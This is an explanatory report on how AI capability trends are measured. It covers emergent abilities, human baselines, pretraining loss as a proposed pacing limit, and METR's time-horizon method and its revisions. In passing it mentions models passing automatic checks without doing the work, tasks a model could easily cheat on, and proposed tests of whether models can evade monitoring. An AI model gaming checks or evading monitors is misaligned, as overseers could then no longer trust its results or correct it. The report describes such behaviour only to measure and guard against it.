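The choice of scale caused a long argument about "emergent abilities", which researchers in 2022 defined as abilities that larger models have, smaller models lack, and that could not be predicted from the smaller models. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give a well-known example from three-digit addition in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

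In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many apparent sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring. If a model gets each token (piece of text) right with probability p, its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is about p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 25% to 50, 75 and 90% raises the score from 0.1% to 3, 24 and 59%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, even though the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 3.75 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5.

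"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. It used four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy jumped at the largest sizes for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token additions, deletions or replacements needed to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. Because a test with 100 questions is too small to distinguish a score of 0.1% from zero, they also generated more questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

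Next, the researchers looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks on which others had reported emergent abilities. Over 92% of the reported cases used one of two scoring rules that give an answer either full marks or none. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump using image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size. They counted an image as reconstructed only if the error was below a cut-off, which made the ability to reconstruct images seem to appear suddenly as the networks grew. They also point out that BIG-Bench offers close to 90,000 combinations of task, metric and model family by their count, so a few would probably show a jump by chance.

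Later work accepts that scoring can create jumps, but not that it explains all of them. Berti and colleagues object to both of the redrawn, smoother curves. Token edit distance scores 2724 as nearly right when the sum is 9724, although it is off by 7,000. The chart with more test data uses a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more height than a rise from 1% to 10%, so a large jump looks like part of a gentle slope.

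Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models. On four of twelve tests, including MMLU, every model stayed at the level of random guessing until its training had passed a certain point. The researchers rescored two of the four tests using the probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, and found the same pattern. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden changes under continuous measures.

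Two results in the survey by Berti and colleagues suggest how both sides could be partly right. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, the models split into a group that had learned the task and a group that hadn't, and the share that had learned it grew smoothly with size. A chart with one model per size can therefore show a jump or a gentle rise, depending on the models' random starting points. Sun and Wang compared more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps in that comparison. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

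These experiments mostly plotted ability against model size, but the same arithmetic applies when the horizontal axis is time. SWE-bench Verified gives no credit for a code change that fails even one test, and FrontierMath gives none for a nearly correct answer. Scores on these benchmarks can stay near zero through years of steady improvement in ability and then rise sharply.

### Human performance as the baseline

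Charts can also put different tests on one axis by measuring each against human performance. A widely copied chart by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues in *Dynabench* (2021) sets the first AI result on each test at −1 and human performance at 0. Our World in Data, which publishes charts on global trends, uses −100 and 0 in its version, and Stanford's AI Index sets human performance at 100%.

When a chart places the first AI result and the human score at the same two heights for every benchmark, each line has the same distance to rise to reach the human score, however far apart the original scores were. Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and the first AI systems scored 40% on one and 80% on the other. A gain of 5 percentage points then covers a tenth of the distance on the first test and half of it on the second.

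The choice of people matters even more. When Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, they gave two human scores. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. The researchers put expert performance at about 89.8%, based on the 95th percentile of people who sat the original exams, with educated guesses where they had no data. Dividing the models' scores by each baseline gives:

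| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4.1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 43.9% | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| Crowd workers = 100 | 127 | 250 | 261 |
| Estimated experts = 100 | 49 | 96 | 100 |

AI had already passed the crowd workers' score in 2020, but GPT-4 was still just short of the expert estimate in 2023. Both baselines are defensible, but the crowd workers scored only about ten points above random guessing, and the expert estimate doesn't describe a real person, because nobody is in the top 5% in law, medicine, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. The date when AI is said to have overtaken humans on a test therefore depends on whom the test's makers recruited, how much time they allowed and whether they used the average or the best result.

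The expert baseline also creates a misleading plateau. A perfect MMLU score would be only 111 on that scale, and errors in the exam's official answers lower the practical limit to about 104. Lines on such a chart climb quickly to human level and then flatten just above it because scores can't go much higher. A reader could easily conclude instead that AI stalls once it matches people.

### Date, compute or cost

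To predict when models will reach a given level, a forecaster needs release dates on the horizontal axis. But a trend over time combines the effects of everything that changed between releases, including larger budgets, cheaper chips and better methods. Plotting against training compute instead separates out some of these effects. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) treats release date and training compute as alternative inputs for predicting benchmark scores.

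A model's position on a chart can change greatly when the horizontal axis shows compute instead of date. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that one of its models matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic's model used about half as much compute as GPT-3 and cost roughly $0.5 million. It is level with another recent model when plotted by date, but when plotted by compute it sits to the left of GPT-3, a 2020 model, and far above it.

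According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records for capability. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about five times that amount by Epoch AI's estimate. On a chart of capability against compute, the record-setting Claude models would sit above and to the left of Grok 4, so a single line through all of them could slope downwards, as if more compute made models worse. Analysts avoid this by drawing a separate line for each year or training method and using the distance between the lines to show how much methods have improved.

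Plotting progress against cost changes the curve's shape again, because the price of a given amount of compute falls as chips improve. If a developer exactly repeats an older training run, the new model appears further left than the original on a cost axis but at the same position on a compute axis. Cost is more useful for judging who can afford to build a model, and compute for judging how efficient the training methods are.

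### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies track pretraining loss on the vertical axis. He also published OpenAI's own loss figures, which companies usually keep secret. He argued that AI developers mostly draw on abilities that come from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and that progress in this process is the key to understanding advances in AI.

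*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to the actual next word, "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in a text that the model has not trained on. It is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

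On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904 and GPT-4.5, a much larger model, about 0.876. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 40.5% to 41.6%. That small gain multiplies with each token, so GPT-4.5 would give a typical 1,000-token passage a probability about a trillion times as high as GPT-4o would.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a bent line to the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital, METR's range for the speed-up is four to ten times.

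Capability indices and loss give curves of nearly opposite shape for the same years. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its combined index, the ECI, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, during that same period. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, attributes that acceleration mainly to OpenAI's models, the same models whose loss barely changed. In 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, the indices showed no speed-up of comparable size.

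Anthropic's chief science officer answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and set the loss of particular models beside their scores on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, give the figures:

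| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Converting both measures into months of progress makes them easier to compare. From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about one month of progress at the pace before 2026. The AECI rose by 22 points, about 19 months of progress at the earlier pace of Anthropic's own models. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss improved by 15 months of progress and the AECI by only nine months. Radar Digital notes that the AECI scores come from tests run under differing conditions, but that is unlikely to account for a 22-point rise.

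*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't reflect that gain because it is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

Without that stage, loss predicts test performance very well. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss did equally well on twelve tests, whether large and trained on little text or small and trained on a lot. All their models were trained on the same text, divided into tokens the same way, and shared a basic design. The finding supports Pachocki's case for successive pretrained models within one company. Kaplan also calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Another advantage is that loss has kept falling while one benchmark after another has saturated.

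Pachocki wants companies to agree on levels of loss and other measurements that they won't pass until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects to using loss as a limit. A limit on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. He also warns that developers can change the loss by organising training or formatting the test differently, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

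### How solid is the loss curve?

Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 900. If the passage has 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90. If longer tokens reduce the count to 900, the loss is 1.00 for an equally good prediction. OpenAI switched to a larger set of tokens with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, GPT-4o's improvement over GPT-4 was larger than it looks, and part of the flat stretch is an artefact of the switch. Measuring loss per character would avoid the problem.

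Loss depends on the choice of text, much as a benchmark score depends on the choice of questions. OpenAI measured it on code from its own software, and its test set is small. Developers adjust the share of code in the training data, according to Raschka, and a model trained on more code should predict code better even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Anthropic uses different text, so Kaplan compares the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

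No model can reach zero loss, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this unknown floor among the difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. The floor's value affects how large an improvement looks. A drop from 0.904 to 0.876 removes 7% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but 27% if it is 0.8.

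Release dates may explain some of the bend in 2026. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that a model from around March 2026 then put the accumulated research to use all at once. A chart that records only finished models would show steady laboratory progress as a long flat stretch followed by a steep fall. The writer offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know it is right.

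METR's researchers hypothesize that the indices didn't bend at the same time because models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. At Anthropic, the two measures have recently moved together. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report, describes an internal model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than its predecessors.

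Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could deliberately stay above a limit on loss. For instance, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable but predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan would instead combine a capability score such as the ECI with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score would reflect gains from reinforcement learning, but it would again depend on which benchmarks were chosen.

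## How is the METR time-horizon trend built, and how far have its own revisions moved it?

A time horizon expresses AI capability as the time a skilled person needs for a task. METR first published its chart of time horizons in March 2025 and revised it three times in 2026. The first revision changed some models' horizons by more than half but shortened the recent doubling time by only about a fifth.

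### From timed tasks to a trend line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from three sources: HCAST, a varied set of software tasks; RE-Bench, a handful of long machine-learning research problems; and 66 short tasks that the researchers wrote. The first version of the suite, TH1, had 170 tasks.

METR measures most task lengths by timing people. It hires contractors with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates its length. The contractors start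 without background on the task, which makes them slower than someone who already knows the code, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

METR then tries each model on a small practice set and chooses a suitable scaffold. In the full run, the model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. Afterwards, reviewers look for attempts in which the model passed the automatic check without doing the work.

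The next step turns these passes and failures into a curve for each model:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The index estimates a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas here the human time fixes a task's difficulty in advance. Nguyen and Fithian have tested that assumption by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time.

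Many tasks are variations on each other, so METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 tasks therefore has as much influence as four unrelated tasks. The suite METR used in early 2026 had about 230 tasks in 80 families.

METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. Solving the equation for p = 0.8 gives

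80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a β of 2, the 80% horizon is half the 50% horizon. With a β of 1 it is a quarter, and with a β of 0.6 about a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve for such a model looks like this:

| Task length | Predicted success |
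|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 93% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small change in the required reliability moves the horizon a long way. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes how large the gap is between the 50% and 80% horizons. If a model ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its success rate would have a half-life, and its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be almost four hours, over three times the reported figure.

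One reason for the flatter curve is that tasks of equal length aren't equally hard for a model. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon was in the middle of that range, but its success or failure on a given task was often nearly certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

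The last step is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b. For example, on the suite METR introduced in January 2026, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

The trend line is meant to track frontier models, and METR classed 17 of the 33 models with TH1 estimates as state of the art. The original fit gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and Kwa and colleagues noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. They extrapolated that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. Going from o3's horizon of about 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours requires 6.5 doublings, which would take just under four years at seven months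 each. It would take 19 months at 89 days each, the doubling time in METR's next version for models since 2024.

### The January 2026 suite

TH1.1 is the suite behind that faster pace. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. Of the 228 tasks in the new suite, 102 are unchanged. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

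| Model | TH1 horizon | TH1.1 horizon | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

TH1.1 lowered the time-horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. From the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which was almost three years old by then, and the rest from the higher estimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

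How much this matters for the trend depends on where the line starts:

| Models in the fit | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time | Growth per year, TH1 | Growth per year, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6 times | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10 times | 17 times |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks. METR used the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for both trend lines because rerunning these models on the new suite would have required a substantially different scaffold. The three models are the furthest from the middle of the period, so they strongly influence the slope. METR noticed that the points now fit a straight line slightly less well.

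METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% faster on TH1.1. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, which means 26% more doublings per year and a yearly growth factor 50% larger. The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside the 95% confidence interval METR gave for the old one, 129 to 211 days. But that interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and TH1.1 kept most of the old ones, so a shift this large is more surprising than it looks from the interval.

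METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so that TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend. It says this is a natural result of adding tasks without a strict selection rule. The added tasks came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks only after the original paper, which is a reason to trust each task but doesn't make the set representative.

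The models in the two fits also differ. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33, because some of the others were no longer available and some had been far from the frontier when they were released. The change of software seems to have mattered less. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, where o3's horizon was 94 minutes, compared with 78 on the other system. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was nearly the same on both systems, at 116 and 119 minutes.

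The new suite, TH1.1, made the estimates for strong models more precise. Opus 4.5's upper confidence limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, compared with six of the earlier 14. The task lengths that distinguish the newest models were therefore mostly researchers' guesses about how long the work would take.

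### A mistake in the curve fitting

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in how it fitted each model's curve. Its code had been subtracting a penalty proportional to β² from the quantity it was meant to maximise. Statisticians often add such penalties, a technique called regularisation, to prevent extreme estimates, but this one made every curve slightly too flat.

A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon, because the model passes most of the suite and its 50% point is near the long end, beyond most of the data. It shortens the horizon of a weak model, whose 50% point is near the short end. The error therefore made the trend slightly too steep. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

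The effect on the doubling time is modest. If the horizon doubles every 89 days for two years, lowering the last model's horizon by 20% and leaving the first unchanged lengthens the doubling time between them to about 93 days. A forecast that starts from the latest model's horizon still drops by the full 20%.

### Other reasonable curves

In its note on the error, METR also examined how other defensible choices would change the results. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time and was the most affected because it had nearly saturated the task suite. No task was longer than 30 hours, so there was little data on how the model's curve continued beyond its estimated horizon.

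In one experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it had passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better than the real one, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

The cause is the standard method's penalty for outcomes the curve rates as unlikely. The method fits the curve by maximising log-likelihood. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of failure and the model fails, the log-likelihood falls by 0.7. If the curve predicts a 0.1% chance and the model fails, it falls by 6.9, ten times as much. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. Flattening the whole curve reduces the penalty for these failures, but it also makes the curve cross 50% at a longer task length. A few failures on tasks of a minute or two can therefore add hours to a model's horizon.

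METR tried about ten other ways of drawing the curve. Some allow for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, others give all models the same slope, and a few smooth the success rates without assuming a shape for the curve. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A standard curve that is too flat would produce both changes.

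To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the rest. The version with a single slope for all models predicted best, which suggests that a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The single-slope version would put Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours. Several other methods, including the standard one, performed about equally well, so the test doesn't show which horizon is right.

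### What a few tasks can do

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, including all five from RE-Bench. METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks, which it considers reasonable because models might have seen the public ones in training. Most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, equivalent to about two months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

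Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always solved one RE-Bench problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved, and on three others the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at optimisation problems in general, the kind in RE-Bench. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate and mainly show how much a few tasks can change a time-horizon estimate.

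Task lengths are also uncertain. When METR compared people who did the same task, it found that 80% of individual times were within about a factor of three of the task's best estimate, and 80% of researchers' guesses were within a factor of four. Among the tasks with the longest listed times, more will have been overestimated than underestimated, because an overestimate makes a task more likely to be listed as long. This probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Errors in the listed times probably lower 80% horizons, because some tasks listed as short take much longer, and models fail them more often than expected for their listed length.

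In one of two estimates of how much errors in the listed task lengths matter, METR capped every length at eight hours. This reduced recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, so wild overestimates of the longest tasks can't fully explain them.

The other method goes backwards from a simulation. METR added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose as the error grew, and extended that relationship back to the point where there would be no error at all. For Opus 4.6 the correction came to a reduction of 25 to 40% under the standard curve, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected. Combining the noise correction with the other choices gives these 50% horizons for Opus 4.6:

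| Method | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, no noise correction | 11h 59m | 7h 11m |
| Standard curve | 7h 38m | 5h 20m |
| One slope for all models | 7h 51m | 5h 36m |
| Survival curve (treats failure like a death) | 6h 49m | 5h 13m |

With the noise correction applied, the type of curve makes little difference, but excluding the public tasks still lowers the estimates by around a quarter or more. All the estimates in the table also fall roughly within METR's published uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at the post-2024 pace.

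METR concludes that the sample of tasks matters more than the analysis. It estimates that the uncertainty from the tasks is often a factor of two in either direction, while its alternative curves changed the 50% horizon by at most a third. The confidence intervals already include the effect of chance in which tasks are in the suite, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts. As with the combined indices, resampling can't show the effect of kinds of task that the suite lacks. METR also notes that human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, which is another large source of uncertainty that refitting can't remove.

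Nearly all of these choices would shorten the newest models' 50% horizons and barely change the older models', so they would slow the trend slightly. Lowering the last model's horizon by 40% on the earlier two-year line would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to 98. That fits ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is much steadier than the horizons. Only errors that grow with capability, like those near the end of a suite, can distort the slope.

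### Beyond sixteen hours

By early 2026, TH1.1 was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. It had 19 software-engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. According to Cotra, who works at METR, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

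Cotra's forecasts show how quickly models reached the limit of what METR's task suite could measure. In January she predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, which was more than the long-run trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks. By March she guessed more than 100 hours for the kind of software task in METR's suite, and she doubted that her colleagues could write new tasks of that kind fast enough to measure it.

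METR published the replacement suite, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it contains tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Models did much worse on those of METR's new evaluations that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

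That is about 110 days, almost the same as TH1's 109 days for models since 2024 and longer than TH1.1's 89 days. The fits cover different dates, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it suggests that the 89-day figure depends partly on the tasks and models used. All three figures imply that horizons grow tenfold or more each year, and all are far shorter than the original seven months.

GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week also roughly fits the faster pace. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out. In that time, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 46 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months, and to 24 hours if it doubled every seven months. If Opus 4.6's horizon was really 7 hours, as measured on the private tasks, the faster pace would give only 28 hours, and a working week would mean that progress had been even faster.

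The 12-hour estimate comes from TH1.1 and the working-week estimate from TH2, so some of the difference between them may reflect the change of suite. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, or 0.6 doublings, while seven months at the faster pace amount to only 1.9 doublings. A similar jump between TH1.1 and TH2 could account for a third of the growth since February, and a shift in the other direction could hide as much. Running the same models on both suites would show how much the change affects the estimates.

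Kinniment and colleagues also model a second index, the MCI, and include robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizons. Agreement between two indices is most informative when they use different tasks or different assumptions about difficulty.

It is less clear what counts as one task when the tasks are longer. METR counts work as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour math problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could work on them at once. Cotra points out that longer projects are usually easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one bug, but in a month's work on a website, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory pages.

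If most month-long projects are collections of week-long tasks, a model that can reliably do a week's work might manage much longer projects with good planning and record-keeping. Its measured horizon could then rise sharply without much change in ability. Cotra doubts that splitting projects this way will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, instead of one person. Under that measure, tasks that are long only because they involve a lot of work would count as much shorter than tasks where each step depends on the one before.

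## What do independent reanalyses of the METR data find?

METR's revisions mostly changed one choice at a time. Psychologists have more systematic ways to measure how much such choices matter. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list every defensible way of preparing and analysing the data, run all the combinations and report the full spread of results. A specification curve sorts those results from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see which choice affects the results most. Gelman helped to introduce multiverse analysis in 2016, and Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson developed the specification curve. All four had already described the problem these methods address.

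Combining three types of curve, two sets of tasks, three treatments of human completion times and three starting dates would give 54 time-horizon trend lines. Five nearly identical variants would give five nearly identical lines, so the spread of the lines isn't a probability distribution. The main benefit of comparing them is to show which choices affect the results. In METR's March 2026 note, for example, dropping the 66 shortest tasks and giving every task equal weight each changed the horizons by less than 10%.

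METR publishes most of its results task by task, and outsiders have used them in at least six reanalyses. Together these form an informal multiverse analysis, though each changed only a few analytic choices and they covered different sets of models. All of them used METR's tasks, so their agreement can't show whether other tasks would give the same trend.

### A curve that levels off

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow down, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. METR had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future.

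The choice of scale probably explains much of the disagreement. The curve of Ge and colleagues is

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

where h is the horizon, γ is its ceiling, and σ is the S-shaped function used in the earlier sections. They chose the three numbers that made the squared errors in minutes as small as possible, whereas METR works with the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 10 minutes instead of 5, and GPT-5's at 143 instead of 138. In minutes, the two errors are equal. In doublings, the first error is 1 and the second about 0.05, so after squaring, the first counts nearly 400 times as much.

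A curve fitted to horizons in minutes depends mostly on the few models with the longest horizons. It can miss GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 by large factors with little effect on the total error. A logarithmic scale suits these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its length, often a factor of two either way.

The S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the S-curve because it has three adjustable parameters instead of two and was the only one fitted to minimise errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and also that they judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

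Newer models provide a better test. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's first suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes that August. Doubling these horizons puts the curve's ceiling at roughly 3 to 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit, and METR estimated its horizon on the same suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, slightly above that range. This estimate alone is weak evidence against the ceiling, because its confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

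Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours. It was tested on the January suite, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the earlier suite, but raising the ceiling by 55% brings it to only about 7 hours. That would still be above METR's lowest re-estimates for Opus 4.6, a little over 5 hours, but below the length of the working-week tasks that GPT-6 Astra and other models could finish by the autumn.

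Ge and colleagues also fitted a model that multiplies two S-curves. One represents the abilities of the basic language model, and the other represents the reasoning that developers began to train into models in 2024. They estimated that the first curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

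This prediction has been tested for less time, but it also looks wrong. Extending METR's seven-month doubling from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 7 hours in July 2026. Each component can at most double after its inflection point, so the combined horizon could never exceed four times that, or 28 hours, which is less than a working week of about 40 hours. The switch to METR's November suite might account for part of the excess, but 28 hours is a generous limit, since the first component should have been close to its ceiling by then. Growth was also ahead of both forecasts before then, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours by February.

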